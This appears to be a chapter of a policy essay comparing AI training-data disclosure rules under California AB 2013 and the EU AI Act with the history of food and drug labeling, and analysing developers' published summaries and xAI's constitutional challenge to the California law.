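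Shoppers left fewer records than doctors and journalists did, so these sources may understate how often ordinary people read labels. The intermediaries were also not always on the buyer's side. In *The Great American Fraud*, Samuel Hopkins Adams describes how F. J. Cheney, the owner of Hall's Catarrh Cure, used his advertising contracts with newspapers to get them to oppose laws that would have made manufacturers publish their formulas. AI developers now have a similar tie to some news publishers, which license their archives to them, though other publishers are suing them.

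### When disclosure works

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are skeptical of compulsory disclosure in general. They argue that most people find the flood of information it produces neither understandable nor useful. A single form may be short, but people receive many. American home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues note that these have not stopped predatory lending. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies best to long documents that people see once, after they have decided to sign. It applies less to an allergen statement, a few words that the same person looks for every week.

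Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and were more hopeful, although they found many ineffective or even counterproductive. In their account, disclosure works when buyers receive information they can use and change what they buy, and sellers notice and change their own behavior in the way lawmakers intended.

The sesame rule failed because shoppers' choices did not lead some bakeries to keep sesame out of their products. Shoppers with the allergy read labels closely and had every reason to change what they bought, but they were a small share of customers, and losing them probably cost some bakeries less than cleaning the equipment would have. With sodium, manufacturers changed their recipes, apparently without shoppers changing their habits first, since the amount of sodium shoppers consumed did not measurably change.

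### Whether AI buyers have a choice

The fifth premise of the case for labeling AI was that someone acts on the information in labels. For AI, this could fail at the first step, because a buyer who dislikes what a summary reveals may have no alternative, like a shopper avoiding sesame when every loaf in the store contains it. Shen and colleagues point out that most developers pretrain on as much of the internet as they can get. Every model that writes news well may have needed to train on copyrighted news.

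A buyer who wants documented training data can use Apertus or the K2 Team's models, but will probably give up some capability. An allergic shopper will readily accept a worse loaf, but most chatbot users have a much weaker reason to switch. A large buyer, such as a hospital or bank, can ask for particular terms and has staff to read the answers. If buyers put any pressure on developers, it will probably come from these large buyers.

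### Who could interpret a training data summary

Shen and colleagues would write the laws for journalists, academics and nonprofits rather than for the average consumer, and the history of medicine labels supports this. But a doctor who saw morphine on a label already knew what it did, whereas an expert who reads what share of a model's training data was synthetic can't say much about how the model will behave. The reasons are the same ones that made it so hard to call synthetic data an adulterant.

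Intermediaries have done better when they were looking for something specific. David Thiel could find the abuse images linked from LAION-5B because LAION had published its list. In 2023 *The Atlantic* let authors search for their books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had named as training data for one of its models. Both discoveries depended on access to the dataset, not on a theory of how data affect a model. A statement that a model learned from "books" would not have helped those authors. Shen and colleagues point out that people who want to know whether a model was trained on their information need a way to search the data, and that no current policy requires one.

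Naming Books3 also gave Meta's critics something to use against the company. Meta described the data for its next model only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Shen and colleagues warn of this vagueness and of the opposite tactic, listing thousands of sources without saying which ones matter. Either kind of ingredient list could be accurate and still not help a reader much.

### A short list for AI

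A law modeled on the 1906 list would require developers to declare a few specific ingredients, with amounts where they are meaningful. The drugs on that list had known effects, and a chemist could measure how much of each a product contained. Few features of training data meet both conditions.

The base model is a good candidate for the list of ingredients a label must name, because a bank that bars Chinese models can act on the name alone. Questions from any benchmark whose score the developer advertises also belong there, since a researcher who learns that they were in the training data will know to distrust the score. Material from known pirate libraries would qualify too, because authors and their lawyers could act on the information, even though the material may not make the model worse. Synthetic data in general would be a poor choice until researchers can say when it does harm. A planted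 backdoor can't go on the list, because the developer doesn't know it is there.

Personal information belongs on the list, but requiring developers to declare it could repeat the sesame problem. Removing it from trillions of tokens is expensive, and California's AB 2013 requires developers to say only whether a dataset includes any. A developer can answer yes, stop filtering, and still have a correct summary. The answer would also be much the same for every model trained on the web, so it would not help anyone choose between them. Requiring developers to report how much personal information remains after filtering, and what kind, would distinguish careless developers from careful ones. The risk of a lawsuit gives developers the opposite incentive with pirated books, so a lawmaker should expect them to declare too much personal information and too little pirated material.

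The law would also have to require developers to search for pirated books and describe the search. Otherwise, a company that has never looked could leave the entry blank and truthfully say it knows of none.

A short list like this would probably help most buyers more than a full one, because they could act on it without knowing much about AI. A fuller description would still help researchers and authors who look for things lawmakers did not foresee, as *The Atlantic* did with Books3. Packaged food already carries both, with allergens on a separate line beside the complete ingredient list.

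## What AI developers must now publish about training data

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a general description of all their training data. Neither adopted a short list of named ingredients. California lets each developer choose the format, while the EU has a standard template with checkboxes and fields to fill in.

### What the two laws require

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system for the public to post documentation about its training data online. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post again before releasing a substantial modification, defined as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through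 fine-tuning.

The exemptions are narrow. They cover systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defense or national security systems that only a federal entity can use. The law also does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a hospital that builds a model for its own doctors apparently does not have to publish documentation.

The documentation must include "a high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. The bill was originally stricter. According to Shen and colleagues, it called for "a description" until industry groups objected that this requirement was vague, technically difficult and a threat to trade secrets. Legislators later limited the law to generative AI and let developers give the size of their data in general ranges. Opponents also wanted the law to apply only to high-risk systems, but the final text does not include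 that limit.

The law counts testing as part of training, so a developer's summary should include benchmarks used only to test a finished model. But nothing requires the developer to separate those benchmarks from the data the model learned from, so a reader who finds a benchmark in the summary can't tell whether the model learned from its answers.

The EU rule, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. It also covers models that developers give away. Developers have had to publish a summary of the training data with each new model since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027, to do so for older ones. A developer that cannot reconstruct the data behind an older model must state what is missing and explain why. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary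 of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details.

| Subject | California | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, a list of the main websites scraped, and general descriptions of most other sources |
| Amount | The number of data points, in general ranges | One of three size bands for each kind of data, such as text or images |
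| Content | The types of data points | The types of content and the languages |
| Copyright | Whether the datasets include protected material | How the developer respects owners who have opted out |
| Licenses | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether it has commercial licenses, and for which kinds of data |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services |
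| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | What it did to remove illegal content |
| Dates | When it collected the data and first used them | When it last collected data, and when its crawlers ran |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the EU market |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the purpose of the system | Not required |
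| Base model | Not mentioned | Its name, with a link to its summary |

A developer could meet most of the California requirements with a yes, a no or one sentence each. The EU template requires some names, but mostly of sources that are already public. A developer must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind that went into the model. It must name a private dataset from a third party only if the dataset is already publicly known. For data licensed from publishers and other owners, it ticks a box and states whether the material was text, images or something else. The Commission reasons that owners who signed a license already know about it, but a reader who wants to know which newspapers a model learned from does not.

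The template requires more detail about scraped websites. A developer must name the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company has to name only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of 20 million domains, a large developer's list would have two million names. It would still leave out sites the developer obtained through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, because the template treats such an archive as a dataset.

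The size bands reveal very little about how much data a model was trained on. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one model in the middle band may have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. On a personal blog, Maynard compares eleven published entries and finds six in the top band, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top band groups xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an open model that has only three billion parameters.

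The template does not require developers to disclose what share of the training data comes from each source, or even to rank the sources by size, the way ingredients are ordered on a food label.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

The two laws differ most over models like Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In California, any material change makes the modifier a developer with its own duty to publish. (Shen and colleagues describe a late amendment as limiting the duty to original developers, but the enacted definition still includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.)

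In the EU, a company or other party that modifies an AI model must publish a summary of its training data only if the change is big enough to make it the provider of a new model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount instead. For most models the fixed amount is 10²³ arithmetic operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. For the most powerful models, which count as posing systemic risks under the AI Act, it is 10²⁵. The threshold is indicative, so officials can depart from it.

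Under the EU rule, a modifier above the threshold describes only the data it added, but must also name the original model and link to that model's summary. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, as Cursor's executive said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold. The EU rule would then require Cursor to name its base model, while AB 2013 would not.

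Most fine-tuning is far smaller. Suppose a small California company sells LeaseHelper, a chatbot that explains rental contracts to tenants. It starts from Birch, an invented open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens from four sources:

- 40,000 signed leases, bought from a property manager, with the tenants' names still in them
- three textbooks on housing law, which the company bought and scanned
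- pages scraped from 2,000 websites that advise tenants
- questions and answers generated by Quill, a commercial chatbot.

The company then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that steer tenants toward its own paid mediation service.

The computing needed to train a model of a given size rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The company has therefore used about one fifty-thousandth of the computing that went into Birch. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, so it can sell LeaseHelper in Europe without publishing a summary. The right-hand column below shows what the template would require if there were no threshold.

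| Fact about LeaseHelper | In the California summary | In an EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| It is built on Birch | Probably nothing | Birch's name, and a link to its summary if there is one |
| 40,000 leases | Purchased contracts, including personal information | A private dataset of contracts, including personal data |
| Three textbooks | Some of the data is under copyright | A line about digitized books |
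| 2,000 websites | Publicly available websites | The names of 100 domains |
| Answers from Quill | The company used synthetic data | Quill's name |
| 300 million tokens | A general range | Less than 1 billion tokens |
| The reward for promoting mediation | Probably nothing | Nothing |

The California column depends partly on how a court would read the law. The phrase "high-level summary" suggests that a category would be enough, though "sources or owners" might seem to require the property manager's name. It is also unclear whether the law covers the data used to train Birch before the company downloaded it. The law covers "data used by the developer" to train the system, which would exclude that earlier data, but it also refers to datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include it. The narrower reading seems better, because a company that fine-tunes an open model often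 has no way to find out what the model was trained on.

A tenant who read both summaries would still not learn which textbooks the company used, whose leases it bought, or how much of the training text came from Quill. Neither law requires the company to disclose what it rewarded the model for, though that may matter more to tenants than anything in the table. California requires a description of how the datasets serve the system's purpose, but the company could truthfully answer that the datasets help LeaseHelper explain leases. Nearly all of LeaseHelper's ability in English, law and arithmetic comes from Birch, and only Birch's developer would have to describe Birch's data.

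A link to the base model's summary helps only if that summary exists. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, published a summary for SmolLM3, a model it had modified from an earlier one, but gave no details of the earlier model. That may be because the earlier model's summary isn't due until 2027. Readers can trace Apertus back to its beginnings, but until 2027 a developer can follow the EU rules without making that possible for its own model.

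### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers every system the company offers in the state. OpenAI writes that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and staff, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens." It adds that some of the data may be copyrighted and some may include personal information. These statements would be true of almost any large developer. Shen and colleagues report that Google also wrote a single statement for all its AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

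OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, is seven pages long. It puts the model in the top size band for text, images, audio and video. It names three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data for it, but not the "third-party models" that also did so. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. OpenAI did not tick yes or no on whether it has licenses from copyright owners. It added a third box, "Other," and described its broad partnerships. It listed the types of site it scraped, such as patent repositories and legal resources, rather than the main domains.

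OpenAI ticked "No" for whether it had trained the model on people's interactions with that model, which had not yet been released. In the next answer, it explains that it may have used conversations from ChatGPT. The dates are also puzzling. OpenAI states in the California document that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary it gives March 2013 as the start of the crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI does not explain it.

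Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) has similar gaps. Anthropic names Common Crawl and mentions specialized datasets from two platforms, but doesn't identify the datasets. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists only a few types of site and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net." Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about user data. It confirms that it trains on chats and coding sessions when users allow it, and that it may use data from employees who try out internal models. It also says some of the data comes from "acquired physical texts," but gives no titles or quantities.

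Anthropic's California disclosure is longer than OpenAI's. Shen and colleagues consider it the most detailed of those they compared, as does Johnston in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Johnston, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI companies, still thinks it falls short of the law. The disclosure refers readers to Anthropic's technical documents for the dates of data collection, but Johnston could not find them in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest model. Anthropic's answer on whether the data include aggregate consumer information is that they may, to the extent that such information is on the public internet. An AI detector classified the whole disclosure as machine-written, which does not make it wrong but may explain why so much of it could apply to any developer.

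Johnston also quotes Anthropic's statement that its datasets contain "billions of tokens." In the EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion. The two documents may cover different models, and 10 trillion can be described as 10,000 billion. But few readers would infer a number that large from the word "billions," so the statement, like the label on the cider vinegar, may be true but misleading.

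xAI has published a California disclosure too, even though it is suing to block the law, and Johnston finds it as vague as OpenAI's. In its EU summary for Grok, xAI left out any mention of removing child sexual abuse material from the part on illegal content, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, has reviewed more of these summaries than anyone else.

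### How the summaries score

The lab's method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which breaks the EU template into 242 items, rates each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to the important ones. It combines the ratings into a transparency score, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measures whether readers can find and understand it. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result.

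In January 2026, researchers searched for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Four smaller developers had published summaries, including SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that had fine-tuned a Mistral model for Polish. The researchers also scored a similar document from Microsoft, which the company had not labeled as an EU summary.

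| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores mainly measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little, so it could score 94.7 percent for usefulness without naming any source. The researchers also treated optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who gave extra information, so a company that did exactly what the law required would lose points. They scored "correctness" without access to the training data, so they could not check the answers against it.

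Many more summaries had appeared by the time the EU began enforcing the rule on August 2, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by August 7, and its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. The tally also lists 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. Large companies probably published more because of the enforcement deadline than because of the original duty, which they had ignored for months.

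The quality has not improved in the same way. The AI Accountability Lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Grok 4.5 a C for both. GPT-5.5 received the same grades as GPT-6 Astra, with scores of 67.6 and 47.5 percent. Every model with an A for transparency comes from a European developer, and most of these developers promote openness. In August, the lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not state which version, so website owners could not check whether it included their site.

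Large developers risk more by answering fully, because more people are suing them. But volunteers and public institutions have filled in the same form, so the amount of work is a weak reason to give vague answers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on 100 indicators, of which training data is only one area, using what they publish and what they tell the researchers. The 2025 edition contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find the summary that EU law requires for any of the four IBM models on its list.

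### What an author can find out

The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells copyright owners that the summaries will give them "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets." But a novelist cannot find out from the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 whether either model was trained on her book. OpenAI discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and that its sources included Common Crawl. Anthropic discloses that it used some physical books.

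Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, a mismatch between a transparency law's stated goal and the information needed to achieve it. They sort disclosures into two levels. The first describes the data (level 1a) or how the developer obtained them, including licenses, vendors and the people who labeled them (1b). The second gives access to the data, which can let a person ask whether a particular item is in the dataset (2a), examine a sample (2b) or examine the whole dataset (2c).

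The California and EU summaries contain only descriptions of the data, which are enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a clear yes or no. An auditor checking whether the data represent the population needs at least a large random sample. The novelist needs level 2a, as does a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark. Level 1b could reveal whether companies paid data labelers fairly, but neither law requires them to disclose labelers' pay or working conditions.

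The Commission chose not to require developers to list individual works. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed," and the Commission concluded that a list of works would go further than the Act allows. It probably read the wording correctly, but it also expects this one summary to serve copyright owners, people whose personal data developers used, companies building on the model, researchers and competitors. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing a clear objective first and then requiring the information needed to meet it. A law meant to protect novelists' copyright would require quite different information from one meant to help companies check for biased data.

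The Commission recommends that developers answer copyright owners' questions about websites missing from the published list, but answering is voluntary, and the recommendation covers only what a developer took from a particular domain. It would help a newspaper more than a novelist, whose book could have come from a scanned copy or from a pirate library at an address the novelist doesn't know. The public learned through a lawsuit that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and Johnston notes that its California disclosure does not mention the books.

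Even if people had a right to ask whether a book was in the training data, the answer would be somewhat uncertain. A search for exact passages would miss a translation or close paraphrase, and it might find a passage that the developer had collected from a review rather than from the book. Much as food officials had to define jam, lawmakers would have to define what counts as including a work.

In the United States, a bill called the TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work have a court clerk issue a subpoena for records identifying which of her works it had used. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it could show otherwise. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in July 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

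The novelist and the people who wrote LeaseHelper's three textbooks could use the TRAIN Act. The tenants could not, because the act protects copyright and not privacy. They would know from the California summary that LeaseHelper's data included personal information, but not whether any of it was theirs.

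## Trade secrets and compelled disclosure

California requires developers to publish only "a high-level summary" of their training data, partly because industry groups warned legislators about trade secrets. Whiskey blenders had given Congress the same warning, and in 1906 Congress adopted a compromise that food labels still follow. xAI argues in court that even California's summary would disclose too much.

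### The trade formula exemption

Section 8 of the 1906 Act ended with a proviso for proprietary foods, meaning branded products made to a private recipe. If such a food had "no unwholesome added ingredient," its maker did not have to reveal the "trade formulas," except where the Act required it to prevent adulteration or misbranding. A maker who added something harmful therefore lost the exemption, and nobody could use it to excuse a false label. (The distinctive-name proviso, which helped Bred Spred, was a separate clause that excused foods from standards.)

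Some states wanted fuller labels. Indiana required sellers of animal feed to list the ingredients, and a Minneapolis manufacturer objected that Congress had protected his formula through a proviso in the federal Act. In 1912 the Supreme Court ruled that the proviso limited only what the Act itself required.

*Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919) went further, holding that a state could require labels to describe a product fairly even if that meant revealing a manufacturer's secrets. The company sold a table syrup called Mary Jane, mostly corn syrup with some molasses and sorghum. Kansas officials insisted that the label state the percentage of each, and the company argued that this would reveal its formula and so deprive it of property. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods "without giving to the purchaser fair information" about them.

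Pitney's ruling is still good law, but it does not settle the AI cases. Pitney did not consider whether Kansas owed the company compensation, and the Supreme Court did not extend free speech protection to ordinary advertising until the 1970s. xAI relies on later law on both points.

The 1938 Act kept part of the 1906 compromise by allowing collective names, so a company can write "natural flavors" for a mixture of dozens of substances. Both sides can therefore use Coca-Cola as an example. The Transparency Coalition cites the list on the can, while xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices, compares training data to "Coca-Cola's secret formula." Both are right, because the can names the caffeine and the sweetener, but "natural flavors" covers the part a rival would want to copy.

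The rule allowing collective names has an exception for known hazards. Under the 2004 allergen law, a company that uses a milk protein in a flavoring has to declare the milk. But the law doesn't help people whose allergies it leaves out. Someone allergic to mustard, for example, can't tell whether "spices" includes it.

### When disclosure takes property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

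Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides so that it could sell them. Federal law let the agency use the research when judging rivals' applications and publish what it showed about health and safety. The Court found no taking of property for research submitted before 1972, because the government had not promised to keep it confidential. Between 1972 and 1978 the law did promise to protect trade secrets, so breaking that promise could amount to a taking. The Court found no taking for research submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew when it applied that giving up the data was a condition of permission to sell a pesticide, and it cited *Corn Products* in support.

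In a footnote that matters a good deal for AI, the Court wrote that if publication revealed that a pesticide was harmful and sales fell, Monsanto could not claim the loss as a taking of its trade secret. The loss would come from customers valuing the product less, not from a rival copying it.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for xAI. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to give its health department a list of every ingredient added to each brand, in order of quantity. The department could publish the lists if it found that this could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck the requirement down. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion weighed the three factors courts use for most claims that a regulation has taken property: the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character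 of the government's action. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have destroyed their value as secrets. The state had not shown that knowing every flavoring would make smokers much healthier. Judge Bruce Selya, concurring, would have treated the destruction of a trade secret as a taking in itself, without weighing those factors. xAI now urges the Supreme Court to adopt that position.

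Massachusetts might have done better by requiring less disclosure. Minnesota required tobacco companies to report only whether their products contained detectable amounts of five hazardous substances, including arsenic, formaldehyde and lead, which was too little information for a rival to copy a cigarette.

AB 2013 passed in September 2024 but covers systems released since January 2022. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that this could strengthen a takings claim compared with a law that developers knew about in advance. California can cite *Monsanto* in response, since the state never promised anyone confidentiality. But Monsanto had voluntarily given its older research to the government, whereas xAI had not given its data to anyone. xAI has a weaker claim to have expected secrecy for models built after the law passed.

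California might also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling a chatbot in the state. The Supreme Court limited that argument in 2015, in a case about a federal program that took part of farmers' raisin crops. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides and said that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. Courts have not yet decided which of these two cases chatbots more closely resemble.

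### When disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, which companies also have. Courts choose among three tests when a law makes a company say something.

| Test | Where courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly fitted to it |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
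| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to the state's interest, and no undue burden |

Whether a court applies the *Central Hudson* test or the *Zauderer* test often decides the case. In *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. In *Zauderer*, a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe him no fees, and the Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Judges disagree about whether the *Zauderer* test covers only corrections to misleading advertisements or any plain fact about a product.

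In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit held that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify compelling even a true statement. It ruled for dairies challenging a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The Food and Drug Administration had found no meaningful difference in the milk, and the state defended the law by citing the public's wish to know. The court later limited the ruling to cases where the state has no reason beyond consumer curiosity. In 2001 it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contained mercury, because the labels helped keep mercury out of the trash.

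### xAI's lawsuit

On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. In its complaint, xAI called the law an "unconstitutional trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without payment, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The day after suing, it posted a brief disclosure that, it said, gave away no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law during the lawsuit.

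On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law at xAI's request. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI won only on its right to sue. It faced a real threat of enforcement because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it.

Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had mostly written about the industry in general. It conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use." It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts can review secret evidence under seal, so xAI could have given more specifics without revealing them to its rivals.

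The speech claim was a closer call. Bernal found that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, which normally calls for strict scrutiny. But he was bound by a 2025 decision on an Oregon drug-price law from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Under that decision, speech can count as commercial if it gives buyers information about a transaction they might make. xAI argued that California's real aim was to expose biased datasets. Bernal replied that the language xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation's advocacy and did not appear in the statute.

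He applied *Central Hudson* because AB 2013 had little to do with correcting an advertisement. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training datasets (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He was less certain that the law was no broader than necessary, because neither side had yet produced much evidence. He therefore concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

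On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He did not decide whether a developer that builds other companies' systems into its own must also describe the data used to train them, because xAI had not said that it used any such systems.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused his own case to wait for the result. The company's opening brief in May called his decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It asked for strict scrutiny and repeated its claims about trade secrets and vagueness. In its reply in September, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect for their own models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training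 data?*.

California answered that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product that help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also said xAI had still not identified one secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, told the court that AB 2013 was "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label." The Knight Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, also backed the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed legal test for laws that spread accurate information about commercial products.

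At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28, so developers still have to post their summaries.

Forrest's question is the hardest one for California. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI notes that shoppers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. If information counts as commercial speech because buyers might use it, and the same usefulness justifies compelling it, a state can demand that companies disclose nearly anything. The judges in the Oregon case agreed that curiosity isn't enough, but xAI says they never explained how it differs from an interest in making an informed purchase. The criticism is fair, and comparing AB 2013 to an ingredient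 label doesn't answer it, since ingredient labels are easy to defend largely because people know what arsenic and peanuts can do to them.

Nine days before the hearing, other Ninth Circuit judges suggested where a limit on compelled disclosure might lie in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate disclosure laws. The judges let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They found that the state probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those reports concern other people's conduct and would rely on other people's data or on estimates. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges also rejected a requirement to assess climate risks, which called for predictions and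 value judgments on a contested subject.

Most of AB 2013 falls on the permitted side of that line. What xAI trained Grok on is a fact about its own operations. The law requires a company to disclose whether its data include copyrighted material, but not to admit to infringement. The judges in the climate case noted similarly that no company had to "attribute culpability," according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California would have more trouble defending a duty to describe the data behind someone else's base model. A small company that fine-tunes an open model knows little about its pretraining, much as a retailer knows little about the emissions of a supplier's supplier.

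In the climate ruling, WilmerHale reports, the judges credited studies in which companies cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent once they had to report them. Nobody has shown a comparable effect from the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires, and those published so far are so vague that one is unlikely. Requiring less detail in the summaries would weaken xAI's trade secret claim, but it would also make it harder for California to show that they help consumers.

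The Supreme Court could change the rules for all these cases. Drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision, and on June 22, 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's opinion. It does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*). The companies also want the Court to decide whether businesses in highly regulated industries can expect to keep trade secrets at all, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. If the Court adopted xAI's view of commercial speech, AB 2013 would be in danger, and Sokhansanj points out that the same reasoning could reach required disclosures about finance, the environment and health.

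### A recipe and a list of sources

Food law can protect a recipe while requiring its hazards to be named, because the two are usually separate. A cola's value lies in the blend of flavorings and how the company combines them, but an allergic customer needs only the name of the allergen. Even under the Kansas rule, rivals learned only three percentages and nothing about technique.

With training data, the list of sources may itself be the valuable secret. Suppose a developer discovers that an archive of machine repair manuals makes its model much better at engineering, and licenses a copy. Once the developer names the archive, a rival can ask the owner for a license too, even if it knows nothing about how the developer cleaned the text. The developer's main protection would be an exclusive license, which costs more.

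Supporters of AB 2013 reply that much of this material never belonged to the developer. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its proprietary information. But a selection can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public or belongs to someone else, just as a secret recipe can use ingredients from any supermarket. A better reply is that the law doesn't clearly require developers to disclose their selection. OpenAI's summary describes types of sources that every competitor already knows about, and California has taken no action against the company.

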